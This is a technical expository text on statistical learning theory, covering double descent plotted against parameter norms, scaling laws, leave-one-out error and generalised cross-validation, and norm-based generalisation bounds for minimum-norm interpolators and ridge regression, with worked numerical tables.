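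The main simulation of Wang and colleagues has n = 100, noise variance 0.01 and variances k^(−1.5), and its measured norms and risks follow the predicted curves. With a signal whose k-th coefficient is k^(−1.1), when each underlying direction is scaled to variance 1, the formulas give these values:

| Features p | N | R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 13.5 | 0.14 |
| 80 | 45 | 0.23 |
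| 150 | 32 | 0.098 |
| 200 | 21.6 | 0.057 |
| 400 | 14.4 | 0.031 |
| no limit | 10.8 | 0.017 |

Plotted against N, the risk first falls, turns at about 50 features, and then rises as N increases. At p = 100, both the risk and N are infinite. For larger p, the curve returns along a straight line below the first branch and ends at N = 10.8. *The φ Curve* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the version of this work published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, likens the shape to the Greek letter and concludes that there is no double descent when capacity is measured by the norm, and that the classical U-shape returns.

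That is a fair description of the plot, but it depends heavily on the choice of axis. The risk peaks at p = n when plotted against p, but the peak moves to infinity when the risk is plotted against N, because the norm diverges at the same point as the risk. The risk is U-shaped only along the first branch, and along the second it rises with the norm. In the talk *Be aware of model capacity when talking about generalization in machine learning*, Liu (2025), a co-author of the paper, quotes a sceptical remark by Ben Recht to the effect that anyone free to define capacity can produce any curve they like.

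### Which side is better at the same norm?

In the table, a model with 50 features has a squared norm of 13.5 and an excess risk of 0.14. A model with about 500 features has the same norm but an excess risk of 0.027. Wang and colleagues take this as a general advantage of over-parameterised models. They have a point along this path, because expanding the formulas near p = n shows that the upper branch approaches a line 2κN_∞ above the lower one, whatever the covariance. This gap is 0.08 in the simulation and 12 in the running example with n = 250.

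Their own result for isotropic linear regression gave the opposite order because n varies there, and the interpolator misses some of the signal while the least-squares model misses none. When p varies and n is fixed, the model with p below n misses more. In both cases, at equal norm, the model that misses more of the signal has the higher risk.

The size of the advantage also depends on the division by √p. Many people write the network without it, which divides every squared norm in the table by p. The linear relation above the threshold still holds, in the form R = R_∞ + nκN/p. But the model with 50 features now has the same norm as one with about 140 features, whose risk is 0.12, whereas the model it matched before had a risk of 0.027. Near the threshold, the gap between the branches shrinks to zero. The predictions are the same under both conventions, so I would not rely on a fivefold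 advantage that nearly disappears when the units change.

A model that is better at equal norm is not necessarily better overall. If the noise variance in the simulation is 1 instead of 0.01, the infinitely wide model has a squared norm of 276 and an excess risk of 0.50, while a model with 15 features has a squared norm of 6.7 and an excess risk of 0.43. No model with more than 100 features has a squared norm near 6.7, so none can be compared with the 15-feature model at equal norm. Liu says in the talk, without qualification, that over-parameterisation is still better, but in this example the best narrow model has the lower excess risk.

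### Scaling laws in terms of the norm

A scaling law describes how test error falls as models and datasets grow. Liu contrasts two forms. The usual one for language models adds a power of the model size, a power of the data size and a constant. The norm-based one is a product,

R = Θ(nᵃNᵇ),

where Θ means that the two sides stay within constant factors of each other as n grows.

Wang and colleagues derive the exponents for ridge regression on random features. They set the width to p = n^q and the penalty to λ = n^(1−ℓ), so a larger ℓ means a weaker penalty. The underlying variances are k^(−α), and the squared signal coefficients fall as k^(−1−2αr), with r between 0 and 1/2. The signal is easier to learn when r is larger.

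| Width and penalty | Risk, up to constants |
|---|---|
| q > 1, ℓ > α | n^(−α) · N |
| q > ℓ/α, ℓ < α | n^(−ℓ) · N |
| 1/(2αr + 1) < q < 1, q < ℓ/α | n^(−α/(α+1)) · N^(1/(α+1)) |
| q < 1/(2αr + 1), q < ℓ/α | N^(−2r/(1−2r)) |

In the top two rows, the factor multiplying N is of the same order as the implicit ridge, so these laws restate the straight-line relation. In the top row, however, the risk does not fall with more data, because the norm grows as n^α, as it did for linear interpolators with power-law variances, and cancels the factor n^(−α).

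The exponent of N is negative only in the bottom row, where the model has few features and most of its error comes from signal it fails to capture. Adding features there lengthens the coefficient vector and lowers the risk. For α = 1.5 and r = 0.4, the signal in the table of simulated values, the exponent is −4, so doubling the squared norm should cut the risk by a factor of 16. At realistic sizes the risk falls much less. Going from 10 to 20 features at n = 100 multiplies N by 1.8 and R by 0.6, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.9. Some of the shortfall comes from having only 100 examples, but even with unlimited data the exponent between 50 and 100 features is about −2.3. The norm in this regime eventually grows like p^0.3, but growth this slow becomes apparent only in very large models. The exponents describe a limit, and I would not use them to extrapolate from small models.

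### Networks that train both layers

In a trained network the hidden layer changes too, and none of the formulas apply. Wang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. They trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits, in equal numbers from the ten classes, after replacing 20% of the labels at random. They varied the number of hidden units, trained for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) by stochastic gradient descent on squared error, and repeated each width ten times. Against the number of parameters, the test loss showed the usual double descent. They then plotted it against four measures of the size of the weights:

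| Measure | As the network widens | Test loss against the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Frobenius norm, the sum of all squared weights | rises throughout | double descent remains |
| Squared distance of the weights from their starting values | rises, falls gently, then seems to rise again | no clear relation |
| Spectral complexity, built from the largest singular values of the weight matrices | rises throughout | double descent remains |
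| Path norm | rises to the threshold, then falls | U-shape, then nearly a straight line |

The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and the input is all ones. Only this measure reproduced the pattern of the random-feature model. The result was similar with 10% and 30% of the labels corrupted, although more corruption raised the peak in the test loss.

The Frobenius norm probably fails because it includes the networks' starting weights. Xavier initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the total number of units in the two layers it connects. With 784 pixels, the input layer's squared weights add up to about 177 before training if there are 100 hidden units, and to about 880 if there are 1,000. The norm therefore grows with width whatever the network learns. Subtracting the starting weights removes this effect, and the distance from initialisation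 does fall for a while past the threshold.

The path norm is closer to what N measures in a random-feature model. Apart from bias terms, it multiplies each hidden unit's squared output weights by the squared length of its input weights and sums the results. If all the input weight vectors had the same length, it would be proportional to the sum of squared output weights. *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (Liu, Dadi and Cevher, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer the path norm. For two-layer networks in which it is bounded, the number of examples that guarantees good generalisation does not depend on the width.

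The experiment is small, with one architecture and 4,000 images. It shows the shape of the relation between path norm and test loss. For random features, the inputs determine the slope of the straight part, but there is no such prediction for the network. Without the slope, nobody can convert a difference in path norm into a difference in test loss.

Spectral complexity also does better when something other than width varies. It may track one network as it learns, even though it cannot rank networks of different widths. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) measures it during training in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As training proceeds, the complexity grows and performance follows two scaling laws, which together recover the familiar decline of test error with more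 data.

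## Can the test error be computed from how the norm grows with the data?

When n and d are large, the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator is, to a good approximation, the increase in its squared norm when one more example is added to the training set, multiplied by a squared distance that depends only on the inputs. The calculation requires neither S nor σ². The size of the norm alone does not determine the test error, since two earlier problems had the same squared norm of 7.3 but test errors of 3.3 and 6.2.

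### Adding one example

Let β̂ be the interpolator of some examples, and let (x, y) be a new example. Write e = y − xᵀβ̂ for the error of β̂ on the new example, and D for the distance from x to the span of the old inputs. The new interpolator β̂′ must still fit the old labels. Its predictions on the old inputs depend only on its component in their span, and β̂ is the only vector in that span that fits the old labels. So β̂′ is β̂ plus a vector orthogonal to the span.

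Because β̂′ lies in the span of all the inputs, old and new, the step must be a multiple c of the part of x outside the old span, which has length D. Such a step changes the prediction at x by cD². This change has to equal e, so c = e/D² and the step has squared length e²/D². By Pythagoras,

‖β̂′‖² − ‖β̂‖² = e²/D².

Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, prove this identity both geometrically and by matrix algebra. It holds exactly for any dataset from any distribution, as long as x lies outside the old span.

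The two-feature example illustrates the identity. The fit to the first data point, (2, 1) with label 5, is (2, 1), which has squared length 5. This fit predicts 5.1 for the second point, (2, 1.1), whose label is 6.3, so e = 1.2 and e² = 1.44. The second point is very close to the line through the origin and the first point, with D² = 0.008. The identity gives an increase of 1.44/0.008 = 180, so the squared length should be 5 + 180 = 185, which matches the new fit, (−4, 13).

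The growth in the squared norm also equals the squared distance that the coefficients move. *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution* (2020) bounds how far an interpolator's coefficients move when one example is removed from the training set, and proves that the bound is smallest for minimum-norm interpolators.

### From the identity to a mistake bound

Start with no data, where the norm is zero, and add the n examples one at a time. The increases add up to the final squared norm:

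‖β̂‖² = e₁²/D₁² + … + eₙ²/Dₙ².

No distance Dᵢ exceeds the length of xᵢ. If M is the squared length of the longest input, then

e₁² + … + eₙ² ≤ M‖β̂‖².

Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 and the sign of the prediction determines the class. A prediction with the wrong sign misses its label by at least 1, so eᵢ² is at least 1 for every mistake. The successive interpolators, each predicting the next example, therefore make at most M‖β̂‖² mistakes in total. This is Liang and Recht's mistake bound, and it too holds for any sequence of examples that the model can interpolate. They also prove a lower bound on the sum of squared errors, in which the smallest squared distance from any example to the span of the others replaces M.

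If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, eᵢ² is on average the squared error on new data of the fit to the first i − 1 examples. Dividing by n turns the mistake bound into a generalisation rate: the average of M‖β̂‖² over training sets, divided by n, bounds the probability of misclassifying a new example. But the sum runs over n different fits, so the rate applies to a single predictor only in one of these forms:

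- It holds for the best of the interpolators fitted to the first 1, 2, …, n examples.
- It holds for the final interpolator if either the expected squared error or the misclassification probability never rises as examples are added.
- It holds for the average of the n successive interpolators, with M, the norm and the divisor all taken at n + 1 examples.

Double descent violates the condition on the squared error, because the error increases with more data near the interpolation threshold. The condition on the misclassification probability may still hold there.

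The rate is useful if the squared norm grows more slowly than n. In one of Liang and Recht's cases, two classes are centred at distance μ on either side of the origin, with Gaussian noise of total variance 1 around each centre. With twice as many features as examples and μ = 1, the squared norm stays below 2 in the limit and M stays below 4, so the interpolators make at most 8 mistakes however many examples arrive.

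The same argument without the sign step covers regression. There the rate is much less useful, and Liang and Recht point out that the squared norm grows in proportion to n when the inputs are isotropic Gaussian and the labels noisy. In the running example we can see how bad this is. Even if M is only the typical squared length of an input, which is d, the bound is

dN/n = S + σ²/(1 − t),

and this is never below the baseline of 11. At n = 250 the bound is 12, while the test errors of the successive fits average 8.9 and the last one is 7.

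### The distance is what the bound throws away

The loss comes from replacing D² by the squared length of the input. In the running example a new input has a squared length of about 500, but at n = 250 half of it lies inside the span of the earlier inputs, so D² is only about 250. For a general covariance the average of D² is close to nκ, where κ is the implicit ridge. In high dimensions D² rarely strays far from this average, so averaging the identity gives

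E ≈ nκ · dN/dn,

where dN/dn is the increase in the expected squared norm per additional example.

We can check this against the formulas for N and E under a general covariance. Differentiating the formula for N with respect to n and multiplying by nκ gives exactly the formula for E, for any Σ and any β*. With isotropic features nκ is d − n, and dN/dn is (S + σ²/(1 − t)²)/d. In the running example:

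| n | N | nκ | dN/dn | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 450 | 0.0225 | 10.1 |
| 250 | 6.0 | 250 | 0.028 | 7.0 |
| 400 | 12.0 | 100 | 0.070 | 7.0 |
| 450 | 18.0 | 50 | 0.22 | 11.0 |
| 490 | 58.8 | 10 | 5.02 | 50.2 |

Between n = 50 and n = 250 the growth per example hardly changes while the distance shrinks, so the test error falls. Beyond n = 400 the growth rises faster than the distance shrinks. The test errors at n = 250 and n = 400 are equal although the norms differ, and the product of growth and distance is 7 at both.

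The growth of the squared norm also distinguishes the two problems that both had a squared norm of 7.3. Both had 50 strong directions, 5,000 weak ones and n = 100, and nκ is about 70. The squared norm grows by 0.047 per example when the signal is in the strong directions and by 0.089 when it is in the weak ones. Multiplying these rates by 70 gives the test errors of 3.3 and 6.2.

A single increase is a very noisy measurement, though, so one has to average over many examples. The error e is roughly Gaussian, so the standard deviation of e² is about 1.4 times its mean.

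### Leaving out one example at a time

The order of the examples is arbitrary, so any of them could have come last. Removing each in turn and applying the identity gives n measurements instead of one, all computable from a single fit.

Let K = XXᵀ be the Gram matrix, which holds the inner products of the training inputs, and let α = K⁻¹y. The interpolator is β̂ = Xᵀα, a combination of the inputs with weights αᵢ. Only example i has a component outside the span of the others, so the last step towards β̂ is αᵢ times this component. The derivation above gives the same step as eᵢ/Dᵢ² times the component, so eᵢ = αᵢDᵢ². The i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is 1/Dᵢ², and therefore

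eᵢ = αᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

The leave-one-out error is the average of the n values of eᵢ². Hastie and colleagues present a shortcut formula of this kind for minimum-norm least squares, a counterpart to the well-known one for least squares with n above d. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) gives a closed form for kernel regression that also covers classification into several classes.

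Generalised cross-validation goes one step further and replaces every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ by their average, tr(K⁻¹)/n. The estimate of the test error becomes

GCV = n · yᵀK⁻²y/(tr K⁻¹)².

Statisticians usually write the estimate as the mean squared training error divided by (1 − average leverage)². For least squares in the running example at n = 1,000, this is 0.5/0.5² = 2, the correct test error. For an interpolator it is 0/0. With a small ridge penalty λ, however, the training errors and 1 − average leverage are both proportional to λ, so λ cancels. The formula with K⁻² is the limit as λ goes to zero.

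Removing example i lowers the squared norm by αᵢ²/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. Since tr(K⁻¹) is approximately 1/κ, GCV is approximately nκ times the average of these drops. In the running example, the average drop at n = 250 is 0.028. If the noise is Gaussian, GCV computed from one such training set has a standard deviation of about 1 around the true test error of 7. Measuring the error that precisely on fresh data would take about a hundred new labelled examples.

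Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, gives conditions under which GCV converges to the test error. The ratio d/n must approach a constant other than 1, the eigenvalues of Σ must stay between two positive constants, and the noise must have slightly more than four finite moments. The true function need not be linear, but its departure from the best linear approximation must vanish as n grows. Under these conditions, the largest gap between GCV and the test error over a range of penalties, including zero and some negative values, tends to zero. An earlier theorem by Patil and co-authors (2021) covers functions that are exactly linear and shows that the leave-one-out error and GCV agree in the limit.

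Because the convergence is uniform, the penalty with the lowest GCV is nearly the best one. In Shinkyu's simulations with 100 examples and up to 4,000 features, ridge regression tuned this way did about as well as it did with the best penalty in hindsight. Han and Xu show that penalties tuned by cross-validation are also nearly optimal for estimating β* itself.

In a small sample, the leave-one-out error can be far too low when two data points are nearly parallel. In the two-feature example, the held-out errors are −1.17 and 1.20, so the leave-one-out error is 1.4, but the fit to both points has a test error of 126 on isotropic inputs. Each held-out error comes from fitting one point and testing on the other, which is almost identical, so it cannot show the error caused by fitting both together.

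### Why the norm itself is not enough

The squared norm of the interpolator is yᵀK⁻¹y, while the error estimate depends on yᵀK⁻²y. If we split the labels into components along the eigenvectors of K, a component of size a in a direction with eigenvalue k contributes a²/k to the squared norm and a²/k² to yᵀK⁻²y. The error estimate's term therefore gives much more weight to directions in which the training inputs barely vary.

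yᵀK⁻¹y determines yᵀK⁻²y only when all the eigenvalues of K are equal. In that case, every training input is at right angles to every other, GCV equals the average squared label, and an interpolator learns nothing that helps on new inputs. In the problems with strong and weak directions, the norms are equal, but yᵀK⁻²y is 0.067 for the strong signal and 0.127 for the weak one.

Unlike the norm, GCV does not depend on the overall scale of the features, because the changes to its numerator and denominator cancel.

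We can also compute yᵀK⁻²y from how the norm shrinks under a ridge penalty, instead of how it grows with the data, because a very small penalty λ lowers the squared norm by about 2λyᵀK⁻²y. At n = 250 in the running example, this formula predicts a drop of 0.56 for λ = 10. The actual drop is about 0.5, because the squared norm falls more slowly as the penalty grows.

For a ridge fit with a fixed penalty λ, Liang and Recht replace the squared norm in the identity with yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, which equals the squared norm plus 1/λ times the sum of squared training errors. The extra term is needed because a ridge fit can leave part of its error on a new example uncorrected.

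### Tests on real images

Real features are not draws from a Gaussian distribution with a known covariance. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested GCV on features from residual networks, which are standard for image recognition. An image's features were the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each parameter, so there were far more features than images. Linear regression on these features works fairly well. It misclassified 6.7% of test images on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, compared with 4.3% when they trained the whole network further.

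They computed GCV on five datasets for many sample sizes and penalties and compared it with the error on test images. More than 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the true value, in both absolute and relative terms. The table compares GCV with two alternatives. One is the norm divided by √n, which many generalisation bounds are based on. The other is a formula that uses only the eigenvalues of the sample covariance, a signal strength and a noise level. They fitted the signal strength and noise level to the observed errors, which gave the formula an unfair advantage.

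| Dataset and network | Correlation with true risk: GCV | Eigenvalues only | Norm/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The relation between the norm and the test error has the wrong sign everywhere, with larger norms accompanying lower errors. Heavy penalties could produce this, because they shrink the coefficients and can raise the test error, but Wei and colleagues rule that out as the full explanation. On Fashion-MNIST, ‖β̂‖/√n rose with n even for interpolators, while the test error fell.

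The norm-increment identity explains how both can happen. For the untrained network on Fashion-MNIST, their estimates imply that D² shrinks roughly as n^(−0.66), because new images lie closer to the span of the earlier ones as n grows. They estimate that the error of the best-tuned ridge fit falls only as n^(−0.2). If the interpolator's error falls at a similar rate, the increase in the squared norm per added example must grow roughly as the square root of n.

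The evidence is weaker for interpolators than for ridge regression. The estimates were nearly perfect for large penalties and slightly off for small ones. Wei and colleagues prove that the error of GCV is at most roughly 1/(λ√n), which gives no guarantee when λ = 0. Their theorem also assumes that the sample covariance behaves as random matrix theory predicts, which one can't check directly on real data. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* reports that the leave-one-out error of kernel models reproduces many of the generalisation phenomena of deep learning. Shinkyu's later experiments use only simulated data.

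### Capacity measures that ignore the labels

GCV depends on the labels through yᵀK⁻²y, but several measures of a model's capacity use only the inputs. The oldest is degrees of freedom, the sum over the training examples of the covariance between a label and its fitted value, divided by σ². For least squares with n above d, it equals d. An interpolator's fitted values are the labels themselves, so it always has n degrees of freedom, as Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*. Degrees of freedom therefore can't be used to distinguish a good interpolator from a bad one.

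Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, avoid this by counting effective parameters at new inputs instead of the training inputs. Each prediction of the interpolator is a weighted sum of the training labels. Their effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. For isotropic features it is close to n²/(d − n), which is 250 at n = 250 in the running example and 4,050 at n = 450.

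They used it to reexamine the double-descent experiments of Belkin and colleagues on decision trees, boosting and random Fourier features. They found that in each case the experimenters had switched from one way of adding parameters to another at the peak. For regression, fitting the minimum-norm interpolator to n examples with more than n features is the same as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features, which are the directions in which the training inputs vary. Each new feature adds a coefficient to fit until there are n features, after which it only improves the n combinations. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by fixing the number of combinations at a lower value and adding features from there. When they plotted test error against the effective number of parameters, the curves became U-shaped.

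Wang and colleagues object to this number, as they do to df₁ and df₂, because it contains no information about the true coefficients. It equals n/σ² times the variance part of the excess risk, so it misses the bias, and they conclude that it is less suitable than the norm. The problems with strong and weak directions support their objection, since the effective number of parameters is 22 for both signals even though their test errors differ. But the norm is also the same for both signals, so it does no better on this pair.

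The objection also applies to a stronger claim than Curth and colleagues make. They offer their measure as a better horizontal axis for the curve than the textbook one, the number of parameters, which also ignores the labels. They restrict the claim to methods other than deep learning. They do suggest that the measure could help choose, without held-out labels, among models with zero training error, but they call their evidence, from gradient boosting, anecdotal.

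That suggestion can't hold in general. Suppose we add 4,500 independent features of variance 1, unrelated to the labels, to the running example at n = 250. The effective number of parameters falls from 250 to 13, because the interpolator spreads the labels over so many features that it predicts almost zero everywhere. The squared norm also falls, from 6 to 0.55, but the test error rises from 7 to 10.6. Choosing the model with the smaller value of either one therefore picks the worse model, whereas GCV ranks the two correctly.

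Patil and colleagues propose a parameter count that includes the bias. They ask how many features an ordinary least-squares fit to n Gaussian examples would need to have the same gap between test and training error as the given model. The count is about 71 when the signal is in the strong directions and about 83 when it is in the weak directions. A second version trains the model on pure noise, so it ignores the signal and gives 44 in both cases. The first version distinguishes the two interpolators, but it needs the test error as an input. Patil and colleagues suggest estimating that error first by cross-validation, so their count converts the estimate into a number of parameters and cannot replace it.

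## When do norm-based generalisation bounds match the test error?

For minimum-norm interpolators, a simple norm-based upper bound on the test error is N·tr(Σ)/n. The bound treats the whole norm as the result of fitting noise, so it is too high whenever part of the norm comes from signal. It is close to the test error when fitted noise accounts for nearly all of the norm. This happens in benign overfitting, where an interpolator fits noisy labels exactly and its test error still approaches the best possible value, σ².

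### From a norm to a guarantee

If we pick a predictor before seeing the data, its training error is an unbiased estimate of its test error. A fitted predictor depends on the data, so its training error can be far below its test error. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between the two errors for every predictor in a set at once, including the fitted one. The set here is a norm ball, which contains all coefficient vectors of length at most B.

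The size of the gap depends on how well the set can fit pure noise, which Rademacher complexity measures. Each training example gets a random sign sᵢ of +1 or −1, and the vector b in the set whose predictions agree best with the signs is the one that maximises |Σᵢ sᵢxᵢᵀb|/n. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this maximum. In a norm ball, the best b points along Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ, a vector whose squared length averages n·tr(Σ), so the complexity is at most B√(tr(Σ)/n).

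The Gaussian width of a set of coefficient vectors is the average, over a random Gaussian input, of the largest prediction that any vector in the set makes for that input. *Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) shows that with Gaussian inputs, the Rademacher complexity of a set of linear predictors equals its Gaussian width divided by √n.

For interpolators, the training error is zero and the bound on the test error is the square of the complexity:

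E ≤ B²tr(Σ)/n.

Zhou and co-authors conjectured a bound of this form in 2020. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues proved it for Gaussian inputs in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), up to terms that vanish as n grows. The bound applies to every interpolator in the ball, not only the one with the smallest norm.

Their proof compares what a vector b would do on fresh data with what it does on the training data. If we had picked b without looking at the data, its n training errors would each have variance E(b), the test error of b, and the vector of training errors would have length about √(nE(b)). For an interpolator this length is zero. Gordon's comparison theorem, a result about Gaussian random matrices, limits how much of the length we can remove by choosing b after seeing the data. The limit is roughly hᵀ(b − β*), where h is a single random vector with the distribution of an input.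 Hence

√(nE(b)) ≤ hᵀ(b − β*).

In the running example at n = 250, the left-hand side is about 42 for the minimum-norm interpolator, while hᵀβ* has a standard deviation of only 3.2, so we can ignore hᵀβ*. The remaining term, hᵀb, is at most ‖h‖‖b‖. Since ‖h‖² is close to tr(Σ), squaring this inequality gives the bound.

### Why the leading constant matters

Many results in learning theory hold only up to an unspecified constant. The constant doesn't matter if the complexity shrinks to zero as n grows. But an interpolator must fit the noise, so its squared complexity never falls much below σ². An extra factor of 2 would leave the bound near 2σ² however much data we collect.

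An earlier bound by Srebro et al. (2010) holds for many more data distributions, but Zhou et al. report that it multiplies the squared complexity by 200,000·log³n. At n = 250, this factor is about 34 million. Zhou et al. and Koehler et al. reduce it to 1 for Gaussian inputs.

Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, give another bound with a large constant. It depends on the norm of the interpolated noise and on a local form of Rademacher complexity, which counts only predictors with small predictions. Even with the most favourable constants for Gaussian inputs, their bound on the excess risk is at least about 24σ². In the running example this is 24, while ignoring the features gives 10. The bound is loose partly because their theorem allows an adversary who knows the inputs to choose the label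 errors. They prove that no method can then guarantee an error below a fixed fraction of the noise level.

The constant of 1 holds only in the limit of large n. The theorem of Koehler and colleagues multiplies the bound by 1 + β, where β shrinks as n grows but contains a constant that they show is at most 66. With that value, the theorem guarantees nothing at 95% confidence until n reaches about 13,000. Zhou and colleagues lower the 66 to 32, which reduces the required n to about 3,100. The values below for smaller n are the leading terms of the bounds, not complete guarantees.

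### Isotropic features

With isotropic features, tr(Σ) is d, and the bound for the minimum-norm interpolator is dN/n. The mistake-bound argument gave the same number, which never falls below the baseline. The true test error is lower by tS, the squared length of the signal that the interpolator has captured. In the running example:

| n | N | Bound, dN/n | E | Excess, tS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
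| 250 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 450 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 490 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 50.2 | 9.8 |

The bound is close to the test error in relative terms at n = 50, where the interpolator has learned almost nothing, and at n = 490, where it has fitted a great deal of noise. At n = 400, which along with n = 250 gives the best predictions among these rows, the bound is more than twice the test error.

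No better bound is possible from N, n and d alone. Suppose the labels are pure noise with variance 6 and n = 250. The interpolator has a squared norm of 6, as in the running example, and its test error is 12. Any valid bound that uses only N, n and d must hold in this case, so it must be at least 12 in the running example too. A tighter bound requires information that separates signal from noise, such as the average squared label, which gave the exact test error for isotropic features earlier.

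### Using the alignment with β*

The norm bound is looser than the inequality √(nE(b)) ≤ hᵀ(b − β*) because it replaces hᵀb with ‖h‖‖b‖, which is tight only if b points along h. But h is a random direction nearly perpendicular to β*, while b must partly align with β* to predict well. Only the part of b perpendicular to β* can therefore contribute much to hᵀb.

In the running example at n = 250, consider an interpolator b with squared length 6, and write it as aβ* plus a vector at right angles to β*. The squared length of that second vector is 6 − 10a². The test error is

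E = 1 + 10(1 − a)² + 6 − 10a² = 17 − 20a.

The sharper inequality is nE ≤ d(6 − 10a²), which becomes 17 − 20a ≤ 12 − 20a², or

5(2a − 1)² ≤ 0.

The only solution is a = 1/2, which gives a test error of 7, the exact value.

Zhou and colleagues prove the general version for isotropic Gaussian inputs. Up to terms that vanish as n grows, the test error of every interpolator with squared length m lies within

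m + σ² + (1 − 2t)S ± 2√(S(1 − t)(m − N)),

where N is the squared norm of the shortest interpolator. When m = N, the square root is zero, and the formula reduces to the earlier relation R = N + (1 − 2t)S. Eliminating t with the formula for N gives the hyperbola, so a uniform convergence argument reproduces the whole curve. In their simulations with 4,096 examples, the refined bound followed the test error closely around the double-descent peak, unlike the plain norm bound.

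The range cannot be narrowed. Every interpolator is the shortest one plus a vector v at right angles to the training inputs. At n = 250, adding a v of length 1 raises the interpolator's squared length from 6 to 7. The test error falls to 3.5 if v points towards the missed signal β_out and rises to 12.5 if v points the opposite way. These are the two ends of the range for m = 7.

The refined bound needs S and σ², which the plain bound does not. It is also very sensitive to the norm. If we know only that the squared norm is at most 6.1 instead of 6, the bound gives a range of 5.7 to 8.5 instead of exactly 7. The squared norm of a single fit at n = 250 has a standard deviation of 0.44, well above that 0.1 difference. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any analysis using only the typical size of the norm will have an error that shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4).

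### Fits that do not interpolate

A ridge fit leaves some training error, and the bound has to include it. An optimistic rate is a bound that becomes tighter as the training error falls. Ignoring terms that vanish for large n, the version that Zhou and colleagues prove for Gaussian inputs is

E ≤ (√(training error) + ‖β̂‖√(tr(Σ)/n))².

It holds for all coefficient vectors at once, whatever their length and training error. The formulas for ridge regression give these values for the running example at n = 250:

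| λ | Training error | N | Bound | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 8.6 |

With a penalty, the bound drops below the baseline of 11, which shows that the model has learned something. But the bound is lowest near λ = 500, ten times the best penalty, so choosing the penalty by minimising the bound would shrink the coefficients too much.

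For ordinary least squares at n = 1,000, the training error is 0.5 and the squared norm is 11, so the bound is 9.3, while the true test error is 2. Here too, a sharper version of the inequality gives the exact answer. For predictors of any length, hᵀ(b − β*) is at most about √(dR), so

√(R + σ²) ≤ √(training error) + √(dR/n).

With a training error of 0.5, the only solution is R = 1, which is correct. This version does not use the norm, and it agrees with the earlier finding that when n > d, the training errors predict the risk better than the norm does.

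This bound is just as sensitive as the refined bound for interpolators. It allows a predictor with a training error of 0.51 to have an excess risk anywhere between 0.66 and 1.46. Zhou and colleagues prove that some of this variation does occur, since there are predictors whose training error exceeds the minimum by only a small multiple of n^(−1/2) but whose test error exceeds that of least squares by a multiple of n^(−1/4).

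### General covariance

For a general covariance, with implicit ridge κ and recovered shares wⱼ, the formulas that Wang and colleagues give for N and E combine into

E(1 − df₂/n) = κ(N − Σⱼ wⱼ²β*ⱼ²).

The sum on the right is the squared length of the average fitted vector, whose coefficients are wⱼβ*ⱼ. What remains of N is the squared length of the random errors in the coefficients. The test error is therefore proportional to this random part of the squared norm. Dropping the sum gives a bound that contains only the norm and the inputs:

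E(1 − df₂/n) ≤ κN.

The two sides differ by at most κS. The bound is at least as sharp as the simpler one, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that κ/(1 − df₂/n) is at most tr(Σ)/n, with equality only if all the variances are equal.

In the earlier problem with 50 strong directions, 5,000 weak ones and n = 100, the squared norm was 7.3 whether the signal was in the strong or the weak directions. The simple bound is 7.3 and the sharper one is 6.3. The test error is 6.2 with the signal in the weak directions, very close to the sharper bound, but only 3.3 with the signal in the strong directions. Signal in the weak directions acts like noise, so counting it as noise barely loosens the bound.

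### Benign overfitting

The bound E(1 − df₂/n) ≤ κN becomes tight when κS and df₂/n both approach zero. E then approaches σ² by its formula, and κN does too, because it lies between σ² and σ² + κS. The interpolator's test error therefore approaches the lowest that any predictor can achieve, even though the interpolator fits every noisy label, and the norm-based bound is enough to prove this.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues introduced the term and gave nearly matching necessary and sufficient conditions in *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020). Koehler and colleagues state slightly more general sufficient conditions. Split the principal directions into a strong block and a weak block, and let T be the total variance of the weak block. The interpolator's test error approaches σ² if, as n grows:

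- the number of strong directions divided by n goes to zero;
- ST/n goes to zero;
- n divided by the effective rank of the weak block goes to zero. The effective rank is T² divided by the sum of the squared variances in the block, and for q equal variances it is q.

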